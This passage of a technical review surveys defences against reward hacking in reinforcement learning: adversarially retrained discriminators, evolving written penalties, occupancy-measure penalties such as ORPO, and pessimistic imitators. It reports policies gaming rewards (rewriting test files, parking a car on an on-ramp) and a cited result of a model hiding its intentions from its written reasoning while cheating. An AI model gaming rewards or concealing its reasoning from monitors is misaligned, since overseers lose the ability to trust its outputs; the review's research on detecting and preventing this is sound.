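GAPT also has four handwritten penalties, for invalid output, too much silence, stopping early and repetition. When Wu and colleagues removed them and kept the discriminator, the policy began producing sequences that were not valid music. It stopped following the pattern in the training data, where every chord starts with an onset marker followed by markers that hold it. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output brought back reasonable music, though both scores stayed slightly below those of the full system.

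This failure is surprising, since the original songs contain no such sequences and a discriminator should easily recognize them. The discriminator may not have learned to do so, or it may have recognized them but had too little influence. GAPT adds its rewards together, and its discriminator reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative. A perfectly detected invalid sequence therefore gets a discriminator reward of zero, only 0.69 less than an ordinary humanlike sequence, and a high score for harmony could make up the difference.

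Doubling the discriminator's weight with the handwritten penalties in place lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 and did not increase diversity. The change seems to have trained the policy more to imitate the training data and less to fit the melody it was given.

### Images, videos and a tabletop game

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 in *The Image as Its Own Reward*. Their task reward was PickScore, a model that predicts which images people prefer. They retrained it as a discriminator whenever the generator's images scored higher on average than a set of high-quality reference images. This trigger is sensible because a generator that outscores the images it is supposed to imitate may well be exploiting PickScore.

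Over 1,000 training iterations, the scores on the original benchmark stayed comparable and the images improved. Human evaluators preferred them to images from an ordinary reinforcement learning method in 70.0% of comparisons. The reference images came from another AI system, Qwen-Image, so the discriminator again was not comparing the policy with people. Mao and colleagues also concede that retraining left some of PickScore's biases in place. *CoRe* (2026) extends the approach to video and keeps refitting its reward model using real videos and the generator's latest samples.

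*KlaskTron-IL* (2026) reports a less successful case, in a tabletop game where each player moves a peg to strike a ball. Adversarial imitation trained stably, and the discriminator's accuracy was 55–60%, close to the 50% that would indicate perfect imitation, but the policy played badly. The researchers then found that the discriminator's score rose steadily as the peg got closer to the ball. Experts do stay near the ball, but that is not enough to play well.

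The experiment shows that a policy can imitate the expert poorly even when training is stable and the discriminator's accuracy is near 50%. Such accuracy may mean that the policy behaves like the expert, or that this particular discriminator has stopped detecting the differences. The experiment was not an attempt to replicate VARL or GAPT, and neither seems to have an independent replication yet.

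Developers also have to decide how often to retrain the discriminator, and the right pace probably depends on the task. VARL and GAPT both hold the discriminator back so that it does not overwhelm the policy. Fanconi and colleagues instead warn that one discriminator update per policy step can leave the discriminator undertrained and its reward easy to hack, so they make several updates per step and cap extreme rewards.

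### Penalties in plain language

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) updates a list of written penalties during training instead of retraining a discriminator. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs and their scores, looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to reward, and can add a penalty for one of them. A smaller model then checks every output against the current list. The policy was a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that trained for 200 steps on counseling or creative writing. With the reward model alone, about 60% of its counseling replies came to start with "Okay," and almost all its stories contained the word "galactic." The evolving penalties raised its final score on an outside counseling benchmark from 3.37 to 3.80, and on a writing benchmark from 54.8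 to 60.5. Retraining the reward model once, on about 15,000 examples built from the discovered exploits, did not stop the hacking, and the policy mostly found new exploits. Unlike a discriminator, this method needs no human demonstrations, and people can read what it penalizes and why. But it penalizes only what the language model identifies as undesirable, while a discriminator can respond to differences that nobody has described. Both methods can act only after an exploit appears in the policy's outputs. The paper does not compare its method with a discriminator.

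### How strong were the optimizers?

VARL's policies were small by current standards and came from model families released in 2024. Each trained for a single pass through its data, about 117 steps for arithmetic, 172 for bug fixing and 195 for stories, including the discriminator's warm-up. GAPT ran for 1,000 policy updates, but its policy has eight layers and, by the usual estimate, roughly 25 million parameters, about 300 times fewer than VARL's story model.

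Some fixed discriminators have kept working for as long as VARL's training lasted. The frozen discriminator that Ye and colleagues tested at Microsoft took about 300 steps to fail, and one of the fixed classifiers in the coding experiments by Jiang and colleagues worked well for the first 120. The comparison is rough because steps differ in size between experiments. Neither VARL nor GAPT reports a version with a frozen discriminator, so it is hard to know how much the retraining contributed. On the arithmetic task, cheating rose and then fell around step 30, which suggests that retraining did contribute there.

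The discriminators were also about as capable as the policies they judged. In VARL, both start as copies of the same model, and in GAPT, both have eight layers of the same width. None of these experiments set a language model against a clearly weaker neural discriminator, or varied the capability gap to see when the protection fails. Wiliński and colleagues came closest, with a 3-billion-parameter policy that was judged by a simple formula with eight inputs. Even when refitted, the formula could not have detected any behavior that left those eight inputs unchanged.

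A developer can narrow the gap in general ability between the policy and the discriminator by building each new discriminator from the latest policy. The discriminator may still miss some of what the policy does. When a policy plants a subtle flaw in a long program, its own computation determines where the flaw goes, but the discriminator has to find it from the finished code.

The exploits in these experiments (a rewritten test file, an endlessly repeated chord and an overlong answer) were all visible in the output, and the policy had no particular incentive to disguise them until the discriminator responded. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that their task covers only overt cheating within a single response. They contrast it with a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in which a model under heavier optimization pressure learned to keep its intentions out of its written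 reasoning while still cheating at a high rate. VARL's discriminator for the arithmetic task receives only the finished files, so it would miss the model's intentions even if the model stated them openly.

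## Can a discriminator catch unusual outcomes as well as unusual actions?

A discriminator can catch unusual outcomes if its input includes the situations a policy brings about as well as the policy's actions. This matters when a policy acts many times in a row, because a long series of nearly ordinary actions can lead to a situation the reference policy never reaches.

Suppose a reference policy moves a robot one step left or right with equal probability, and a trained policy moves it right 60% of the time. No single move looks strange, and the KL divergence is only 0.02 nats per move. But after 1,000 moves, the trained policy has moved the robot 200 steps right on average, which the reference policy does about once in seven billion attempts.

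*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a diabetes simulator. One policy tended to give slightly less insulin than the policy it started from, because its reward counted the cost of insulin. Its individual doses looked similar to the starting policy's, but the simulated patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

A penalty on the total divergence would penalize such a drift. Over 1,000 moves the robot's divergence adds up to 20 nats, which is also the divergence between the two policies' final positions. In general, the total over all actions is never smaller than the divergence between outcomes, which is another reason to follow Cohen and colleagues' advice to watch totals. But a penalty on the total also penalizes unusual actions that lead to usual outcomes, while a penalty on outcomes can allow them.

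### Occupancy measures

To compare outcomes, researchers use the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy is in each state s and takes each action a there:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[Σ γ^t · 1{s_t = s and a_t = a}]

The sum runs over the time steps t = 0, 1, 2, …. The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. E averages over many runs. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to 1. With γ = 0.99, a policy that enters a state at step 100 and stays there has an occupancy of 0.99^100, or about 0.37, in that state.

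If reward depends only on the current state and action, a policy's average discounted reward depends only on its occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore get the same average discounted reward under every such reward function, including any that nobody has written down. But an occupancy measure does not record the order of events, so it does not reveal an odd sequence of ordinary states unless the description of each state includes some history.

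### Chi-squared against KL

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend measuring the distance between occupancy measures with the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base) = Σ (μ_π − μ_base)² / μ_base

Here μ_base belongs to the base policy, which has the role of the reference model. Suppose the base policy spends 1% of its time in some state and the new policy spends 50%. With all other states combined into one, the two divergences are

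χ² = 0.49² / 0.01 + 0.49² / 0.99 ≈ 24.3

KL = 0.5 · log(0.5 / 0.01) + 0.5 · log(0.5 / 0.99) ≈ 1.6 nats

The two numbers are on different scales, so the useful comparison is how they grow as the behavior gets rarer. Chi-squared grows roughly in proportion to the rarity, and KL grows with its logarithm. If the base policy were in that state only 0.01% of the time, chi-squared would rise to about 2,500 and KL to only 3.9 nats.

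Chi-squared divergence penalizes a search much more heavily than KL divergence does. Best-of-n sampling with n = 100,000 has a KL divergence of only about 10.5 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 50,000. If an exploit becomes ten times rarer, the chi-squared penalty for finding it becomes ten times larger.

Like KL, chi-squared does not correct the reference model's own mistakes. It is also harder to estimate, because a few very large ratios can dominate it.

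### A lower bound on true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues start from the idea that designers choose a reward because it tracks what they want under ordinary behavior. They call a reward an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. In their traffic simulator, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive as people normally do. The proxy can be arbitrarily wrong about states the base policy never visits. A policy optimized for speed exploits this by parking a car on a highway on-ramp, which keeps the highway traffic flowing freely but prevents the cars behind the parked one from ever arriving.

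They say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. Their Theorem 5.1 gives a lower bound on how the new policy compares:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

Each gain is the change in a reward relative to the base policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The new policy must also avoid any state-action pair that the base policy never visits.

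The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a leftover part with variance 1 − r². A policy at a given chi-squared divergence can raise the average of the leftover part by at most the square root in the formula. If the proxy has risen by more than that, some of the rise must come from an increase in the true reward.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 24.3, as in the example above. The square root is then about 2.95. If the proxy reward has risen by 4 standard deviations, the true reward has risen by at least 1.3. If the proxy has risen by only 2, the bound is −1.2, so the true reward may have fallen.

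The theorem does not require the base policy to be human. If that policy sometimes does things no person would do, the correlation has to hold over those things too. Developers also cannot measure r directly, because they do not have the true reward.

The theorem also does not guarantee that improvement is possible. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy gets the bound above zero. They also prove that penalties on action probabilities, averaged over time, cannot give a comparable guarantee for a broad family of divergences that includes KL and chi-squared. In their counterexample, a policy doubles the tiny chance of moving from a good state to a bad one at each step.

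### How ORPO uses a discriminator

The algorithm that puts this into practice is Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization, or ORPO. In each round, it runs both policies and trains a discriminator to tell which policy each state and action came from. The discriminator's log-odds, d, estimate log(μ_π / μ_base) through density-ratio estimation. ORPO then trains the policy on an adjusted reward:

proxy reward − (λ / √χ²) · e^d

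The average of e^d − 1 over the new policy's samples estimates χ², and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the running example, the overused state is 50 times as common under the new policy, so each visit there adds a penalty of about 10λ, compared with about 0.1λ for a visit to any other state.

The discriminator is trained alongside the policy, as in adversarial imitation. The base policy can produce fresh samples every round, so, unlike in imitation, the discriminator has no fixed set of demonstrations to memorize. But ORPO measures distance from the base policy, which may be a poor model of people.

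Because e^d can become very large, Laidlaw and colleagues cap the penalty and discard the most extreme 1% of values at each end when they estimate χ². Without the cap, training crashed. In their pandemic simulator, the cap was 0.1 and the standard deviation of the proxy reward was 0.08. The theorem rules out visits to states that the base policy never enters, but under the cap the penalty for such a visit was little more than one standard deviation of the proxy reward. Making the caps ten times larger or smaller hardly changed the results.

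### Results in the simulators

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in five environments, with five random seeds for each setting. In the pandemic simulator, the policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out the political damage they cause. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. The table gives the median true reward for the best version of each kind of penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

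| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as actions | not run |

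Training without a penalty led to reward hacking every time. The occupancy penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward in traffic and glucose, but only about 20% in the pandemic simulator. The gridworld result is higher than the result of training on the true reward, so the last column is not an upper bound.

The occupancy column shows the best of four versions and the action column the best of two, which gives occupancy an advantage. This does not explain the results for pandemic, glucose and the gridworld, where every occupancy version beat both action versions. In traffic, the occupancy versions that used only states did worse than the action penalties, and the results of one of them varied greatly between seeds.

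A bigger concern is that Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty weight by looking at the true reward, which developers would not have. The weight can matter a lot. In traffic, the best occupancy penalty had a weight of 0.00004, and with a quarter of that weight the median true reward fell from −1,150 to −54,350, nearly as bad as having no penalty.

Most of the base policies were also imitations of other programs. The traffic policy copied a standard mathematical model of human driving, and the glucose policy copied an automatic insulin controller. The experiments are good evidence that ORPO can keep a policy near a chosen pattern of outcomes, but they do not test whether it can detect outcomes that no human would cause.

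### What the language-model test compared

The language-model experiment did not use a discriminator. The model wrote one response to each prompt, and the whole response counted as a single action, so it could not affect which prompt came next. The divergence between occupancy measures therefore equals the average divergence between the responses. The researchers calculated this divergence directly from the two models' probabilities, and the only real comparison was between chi-squared and KL.

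The policy had 1.4 billion parameters. A reward model with 70 million parameters served as the proxy, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. With the best weights, the medians were close, at 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL, but chi-squared was much more reliable. Its five runs won between 52% and 54% of comparisons with the base model, while one of the KL runs won only 12%. Chi-squared also beat the base model at every weight tested from 0.0008 to 0.08, while KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08.

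Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference between actions and occupancy to matter more for agents that hold conversations and use tools. That probably depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the whole transcript, the KL divergence between occupancy measures is a discounted sum of the divergences between actions, because, given the same transcript, the other party's replies are equally likely under both policies. An occupancy penalty would add more if the discriminator were given a summary of the results, such as which files exist or how much money is left in an account.

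### When no penalty weight works

An occupancy penalty can prevent reward hacking only if the hack is far enough from the base policy and the good behavior is close enough to it. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested this condition in four gridworlds. For each of ten seeds, they trained a safe policy and froze it, then trained a hacking policy on the flawed reward and a good policy on the true reward. They then checked whether any penalty weight would make ORPO's objective rank the good policy above the other two.

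This fails if, for example, the frozen policy earns 10 under the flawed reward, the good policy earns 12 at a distance of 4 from it, and the hacking policy earns 30 at a distance of 6. The good policy beats the frozen one only if the weight on distance is below 0.5, and beats the hacking one only if the weight is above 9, so no weight makes the good policy the best of the three.

The table shows the percentage of seeds for which a suitable weight existed. The soft policies choose at random but favor actions with higher estimated value. The greedy policies take the best action 95% of the time and a random one otherwise. Opryshko and colleagues used the square root of chi-squared, as ORPO does.

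| Gridworld | Soft, chi-squared | Soft, KL | Greedy, chi-squared | Greedy, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Absent Supervisor | 100% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Tomato Watering | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the 16 combinations, no seed had a suitable weight. However, Opryshko and colleagues only scored finished policies and did not train any with ORPO. Training might have found a fourth policy that improved on the frozen one without hacking, even if it fell short of the best. The results also depend heavily on how random the policies are, as the Absent Supervisor row shows.

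Different reference policies may explain why the tomato results seem to conflict with ORPO's success on a similar task. Laidlaw and colleagues trained their reference policy on the true reward and then added a 10% chance of a random action, so a much better policy differed from it only slightly. Opryshko and colleagues trained their reference policy in a version of the gridworld without the misleading object, and it had more left to learn. The second situation is probably more typical, since developers use reinforcement learning to get behavior that the reference does not already show.

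Their own method needs no reference policy. It predicts how learning from each new experience would change the agent, and discards the experience if the change would be worse by the agent's current estimates. Agents trained this way performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, but the method needs initial data free of reward hacking.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

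Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the correlation assumption but use it differently. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This is a max-min problem, since the policy maximizes what an imagined adversary minimizes. The adversary's best choice has an exact formula, which leaves the policy to maximize

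r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

This is also a lower bound on the true gain, in the same units as before. In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 4, it guarantees a true gain of about 1.5 instead of 1.3. It is higher because it subtracts the squared proxy gain, which accounts for the part of the divergence that the policy needed to raise the proxy.

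Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than ORPO's in all their environments, with competitive true reward. The better worst-case returns are partly to be expected, because their method optimizes for them. They still had to choose r by trial, but they compared values by worst-case return, which does not require the true reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

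A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. The worst-case weights then show developers which features the policy is neglecting. This version lost some of its advantage when the test reward included features absent from training.

Both versions need the discriminator to estimate the ratio μ_π / μ_base accurately, and Liu and colleagues argue that ORPO's original discriminator did not. In traffic, its loss stayed near 1.4 throughout training, about the loss of a discriminator that gives even odds to every example (2 · log 2, or 1.39). An ideal discriminator would also have a loss of about 1.39 if the policy had stayed very close to the base. But when Liu and colleagues trained ORPO's discriminator much longer in each round, the policy spent less time in states that the base policy never visits, which supports their explanation.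 Undertraining may not have affected every environment, since Laidlaw and colleagues found that the discriminator's estimates for glucose closely matched the exact ratios.

With the longer training, the discriminator's loss in the traffic environment fell below 0.2 within each round. The discriminator could then almost always tell the two policies apart, at least on its training data, which is when density-ratio estimates tend to be least reliable. Liu and colleagues prove, under technical assumptions, that the average error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. That average covers only states the base policy visits.

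For states outside that range, the theory allows the adversary to make the reward arbitrarily bad, so a policy should never visit them. In practice, someone has to detect such visits. For the continuous simulators, Liu and colleagues counted a state as unvisited if the discriminator's output became infinite. They excluded these cases from the worst-case scores and reported their frequency separately. They found none in the pandemic and glucose simulators, but acknowledge that the discriminator may have failed to detect them.

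## What does disagreement among several models of human behavior add?

Disagreement among models can show that the human data don't settle whether a person would take an action. The models in a reference ensemble learn only from human data, so their disagreement, unlike a discriminator, can flag an unfamiliar action the first time it appears.

Models that fit the same data equally well should agree where data are plentiful, but they can predict different things where data are sparse. A single model gives one number in both cases, so a probability of 5% may mean that people take the action one time in 20, or that the model had too little data to rule it out. The strictest way to use an ensemble is to count an action as human only if every credible model allows it.

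### The average and the minimum

Suppose a teacher can answer a student, ask a question or say nothing, and three models predict what the teacher will do. Each model has a posterior weight, which measures how credible it is given the data so far. The numbers are invented.

| | Weight | Answer | Question | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Model 2 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
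| Model 3 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Weighted average | | 0.66 | 0.275 | 0.065 |
| Minimum | | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the weighted average, which gives silence a probability of 6.5%, almost all of it from Model 3. If Model 2 is right and the teacher is never silent, a policy that always stays silent is infinitely far from the teacher but only log(1/0.065), or 2.7 nats, from the average. This example shows the weakness of a single Bayesian reference, which is that one mistaken model is enough to let an action in. Taking the minimum across the models instead allows any one of them to exclude the action.

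The minimums add up to 0.65, and the 0.35 shortfall from 1 measures how much the models disagree. If all three models had given silence a probability of 6.5% and agreed on everything else, the average would be the same but the minimums would add up to 1.

As one compromise between the two, a developer can add up separate KL penalties for several reference models, each with its own weight. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that, apart from a constant, this sum equals a single KL penalty for distance from the models' weighted geometric mean. An earlier method, which solved an approximate version of the problem, gave the harmonic mean instead. To compare the two means, suppose Model 2 gives silence a probability of one in a billion instead of zero.

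| Way of combining the models | Probability of silence | Divergence of an always-silent policy |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 6.5% | 2.7 nats |
| Geometric mean | 0.018% | 8.6 nats |
| Harmonic mean | 4 in a billion | 19.3 nats |
| Minimum | 1 in a billion | 20.7 nats |

The harmonic mean is nearly as strict as the minimum here, although it was proposed as a way to combine the strengths of different language models, not to make a policy more cautious. Experiments with the exact geometric solution have used only two reference models, according to *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025). Both means are also rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, which hides the disagreement among the models.

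### The pessimistic imitator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use the missing probability to ask a human for help. Their pessimistic imitator starts with a list of possible models of the human demonstrator, each with a prior weight. It has no separate training phase. At every step it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by posterior weight.
2. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
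3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model gives it.
4. With the probability left over, it asks the human to choose the action, and updates the weights on that choice.

In symbols, the imitator's own probability for action a, and its probability θ of asking, are

ν(a) = min over kept models m of m(a)

θ = 1 − Σ ν(a)

In the teacher example, Model 1 passes any threshold. Model 2's share is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, and Model 3's is 0.2/1, or 0.2. When α is 0.2, the imitator keeps all three models. It answers 60% of the time, asks the student a question 5% of the time, and turns to the human the remaining 35%. When α is 0.25, the imitator drops Model 3. The minimum probability of asking a question then rises from 0.05 to 0.29, and the imitator turns to the human only 11% of the time.

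If Model 3 is right, dropping it is a mistake, because the teacher asks questions 5% of the time while the imitator does so 29% of the time on its own. A smaller α makes this mistake less likely but keeps more models, up to 1/α.

An imitator that asks for help still makes actions on which the models agree too common. If Model 2 is right and α is 0.2, the student gets an answer from the imitator 60% of the time and from the human another 21% (0.35 × 0.60). The total is 81%, compared with 60% if the human always acted. But as long as the imitator has kept the true model, no action's total probability exceeds 1 + θ times the human's, so an action the human never takes has zero probability.

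### Why a KL limit to this imitator is strict

Cohen and colleagues propose using the pessimistic imitator as the reference model in reinforcement learning. Let h be the true human distribution, and suppose that h is one of the kept models. The guarantee then takes three steps:

1. The minimum over a set that includes h cannot be larger than h, so ν(y) ≤ h(y) for every output y.
2. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger result, so log [π(y)/ν(y)] ≥ log [π(y)/h(y)].
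3. Averaging both sides over the policy's own outputs gives KL(π ‖ ν) ≥ KL(π ‖ h).

A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the human. The argument compares the two distributions output by output, so it does not rely on the triangle inequality, which KL divergence does not satisfy. The argument also holds for whole sequences, because the inequality in the first step holds for every action and the probabilities multiply.

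For example, a policy that always asks a question is log(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, from the imitator. Its true distance from the teacher is 1.2 nats if Model 1 is right, 0.9 if Model 2 is right and 3.0 if Model 3 is right, so the distance from the imitator is at least as large as the true distance in all three cases.

Cohen and colleagues sum up the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do." An ordinary Bayesian reference forbids only actions it gives the human no chance of taking, while the pessimistic one also forbids actions that, according to the kept models, the human might never take.

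The prohibition is absolute only for actions that some kept model gives a probability of exactly zero. Neural language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability, so in practice a veto would only be a large penalty. A limit of 10 nats would still let a policy always take an action that the human takes once in 22,000 times.

### How often it asks for help

The imitator's guarantee would be trivial if it asked for help at every step. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that it asks less and less often:

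expected value of Σ θ³ ≤ |A| · α^−3 · (24/w + 12)

The sum covers all time steps, |A| is the number of possible actions, and w is the true model's prior weight. Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking shrinks toward zero. The total number of requests can still grow without limit, but the expected number in the first T steps is at most T^(2/3) times the cube root of the bound.

If the weights in the teacher example are the starting weights, Model 2 is right, and α is 0.2, then the bound is 3 × 125 × 92, or 34,500. This bound allows up to about 326,000 requests in the first million steps, which is hardly a reduction. In the first billion steps, it allows up to 33 million requests, or about 3% of steps.

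These numbers also assume a value of α that is too large to be safe. The chance that the imitator ever drops the true model is at most α/w, where w is that model's initial weight. The reciprocal of the weight starts at 1/w and never rises on average as data arrive, so it has at most an α/w chance of ever exceeding 1/α. With α at 0.2 and w at 0.3, the limit is 67%. Lowering it to 1% requires an α of 0.003, which raises the bound on the sum to about 10 billion. The theorem then guarantees no saving until the imitator has run for about 10 billion steps.

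In practice it can do far better. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The agent says yes to each with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the feature. With three clients and four features, there are 3^12, or 531,441, possible models of the agent. A client quits if the recommendations so far strongly suggest that someone is using the wrong probabilities.

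With α at 10^−14, and averaged over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. Clients needed recommendations in about 12,300 steps, so the human handled about 4% of those 12,300. If the models start with equal weights, the theorem's bound on the sum is about 2 × 10^50. The bound is very loose here, but the problem is also easy, because the list of models is small and contains the exact truth.

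The run also shows how cautious such a small α makes the imitator. After 1,000 steps, the leading model gave one client's recommendation a probability of 22%. The imitator gave it 11%, because it still kept a model with about one four-millionth of the leading model's weight.

The theorem covers an imitator that acts on its own. Cohen and colleagues cite it as encouraging for a reward-maximizing policy too. But such a policy may steer toward situations that the imitator would rarely reach, and the models may disagree more there.

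### Could false models force too many requests?

A pessimistic imitator can keep the switching programs that defeat a single Bayesian reference in its list of models without letting them add probability to any action. When such a program stops copying the human, it can only cause a disagreement. The human then chooses the action, and that choice is evidence against the program. But a long list may contain a huge number of these programs, each switching at a different time.

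In the comments on Michael Cohen's 2021 post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano argued that if one model in a list of N is right and each of the others fails at a different time, the imitator may need about N requests to eliminate the wrong ones. He thought it would not be surprising if the intended model of a human took 100 more bits to describe than a harmful one. The harmful model would then start with 2^100 times as much weight as the intended one, and if the number of requests grew in proportion to that ratio, it would be unworkably large.

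Cohen conceded the worst case but doubted that it would arise. Most false models make ordinary mistakes, so early data should eliminate large fractions of the list at once. One request is also enough to expose a single false model, however much weight it has. Cohen guessed that the harmful models would be longer than the true one, because they have to predict the human and also decide when to stop. Christiano replied that a competent harmful model would make very few mistakes before it stopped predicting the human, so ordinary data would not eliminate it.

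Vanessa Kosoy suggested a different rule for cases where a human chooses between two options and always makes the same choice in the same situation. If harmful models have a combined weight of at most ε, the system acts only when the weight behind one option exceeds the weight behind the other by more than ε, so the harmful models cannot have determined the outcome. Christiano agreed that this settles how many requests are needed in such cases, but the number still depends on the ratio of ε to the true model's weight. Nobody in the discussion had a way to measure that ratio, and whether the method is practical may depend on it.

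### What the guarantee requires

The true model has to be on the list. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this infeasible in many realistic settings, since any computer model of a person will be somewhat wrong. They hope that a close approximation would be enough, but leave the proof to others. If every model on the list assigns silence a probability 50 times too high, the lowest of their estimates is also 50 times too high, and since the models agree, disagreement does not prompt the imitator to ask.

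A longer list of models is more likely to include the true one, but it spreads the prior weight more thinly. Since α must be well below the true model's weight, w, the bound on requests grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w, so halving w makes the bound about 16 times larger. Developers also have to estimate w to choose α, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda give no general method for estimating it. They suggest letting the human act for a while first, which should raise the true model's weight quickly if most of the other models make early mistakes.

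Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee is weak for events that are rare among humans, because the factor of 1 + θ can apply at every step and small increases multiply. With 1,000 steps and the bound of 34,500 from the teacher example, the theorem keeps an event's probability below 100% only if the human would cause it with probability below about e^−3,255. The theorem still rules out events that the human would never cause.

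A policy with a KL limit can also run out of permitted actions. In the teacher example with α at 0.2, a policy that always acts has a KL divergence from the imitator of at least log(1/0.65), or 0.43 nats, per step. If every step were like this, the policy could take at most 23 steps within a 10-nat limit. If the kept models have no action in common, every policy that acts has infinite KL divergence from the imitator.

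Cohen and colleagues therefore allow the policy to decline to act, and recommend that it then ask a human. Declining uses none of the KL limit if the policy declines as often as the imitator. They suggest giving interrupted runs a utility of zero, so that the policy acts whenever its limit allows. Rescaling the minimum so that it adds up to 1 would be simpler, but it would weaken the guarantee by 0.43 nats at every such step, or 43 nats over 100 steps.

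Declining to act when the models disagree is safe only if waiting is safe. Christiano asked whether many cautious systems might all stop at the same moment, which could be dangerous. A person also has to be available to answer the system's questions and know what to do in these unusual situations.

### Why an ordinary ensemble may not be enough

The ideal imitator must track every program on its list, which no practical system can do. An obvious substitute is to train several neural networks and take the minimum of their predictions. Cohen and colleagues call this a possible step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophe is possible. They would want a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant modes of the posterior, meaning all the substantially different explanations that still fit the data.

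The teacher example shows how much one missing explanation can matter. Suppose the ensemble contains networks that behave like Models 1 and 3 but none like Model 2. The minimum probability of silence is then 1% instead of zero, and adding 100 more networks like Model 1 would not lower it. A policy that is always silent is therefore only 4.6 nats away, although the true divergence is infinite if Model 2 is right.

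In the discussion of Cohen's post, Kosoy proposed training networks from different random starting points to obtain several leading models. Evan Hubinger doubted that this would work, because networks from the same basic training process tend to behave very similarly, and larger ones may be even more alike. This objection seems serious, because networks that share a mistake will agree on it, and optimization favors behavior that exploits such mistakes.

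### Practical relatives

Cohen and colleagues described a tractable approximation as an open question and reported no experiments with a pessimistic reference model. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 develop related ideas, but none provides such a model for a policy that maximizes reward.

The closest method to comparing several models of human behavior is SeqRejectron, from *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026). It chooses one policy that matches the expert's demonstrations and a small set of other matching policies, called validators. In the simplest version, where every policy always takes the same action in the same state, the system follows the chosen policy until a validator disagrees with it, then stops.

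A symmetry argument shows that the number of validators can be small. Suppose someone draws K validators and one challenger at random from the same pool of policies. Each of these K + 1 policies is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the chosen policy, so the chance that the challenger is strictly first is at most 1/(K + 1), or 1% with 99 validators. Goel and colleagues then use a theorem from game theory to show that, on the recorded situations, some random way of choosing the validators meets the same bound for every policy in the pool, including the expert's.

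This partly answers the worry about missing explanations, because the method picks validators for their ability to catch disagreements. The method works for a pool of any size, and Goel and colleagues reduce the computation to a standard learning problem. For experts who act randomly, the system adds up small disagreements over time and stops when the total is too large. The guarantees weaken gradually if no policy in the pool matches the expert exactly.

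But the method needs recordings of the expert in the new environment, such as dashcam videos without the steering data. It chooses validators to catch disagreements in situations that the expert reaches, and a strong optimizer may reach other situations. The simplest version also leaves an optimizer no choice of action, since the validators must agree on a single one.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) avoids maintaining many models. Its agent assumes that similar situations call for similar actions, and asks a mentor for help when its situation is too different from earlier ones. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall in reward compared with the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero, even when some mistakes are permanent.

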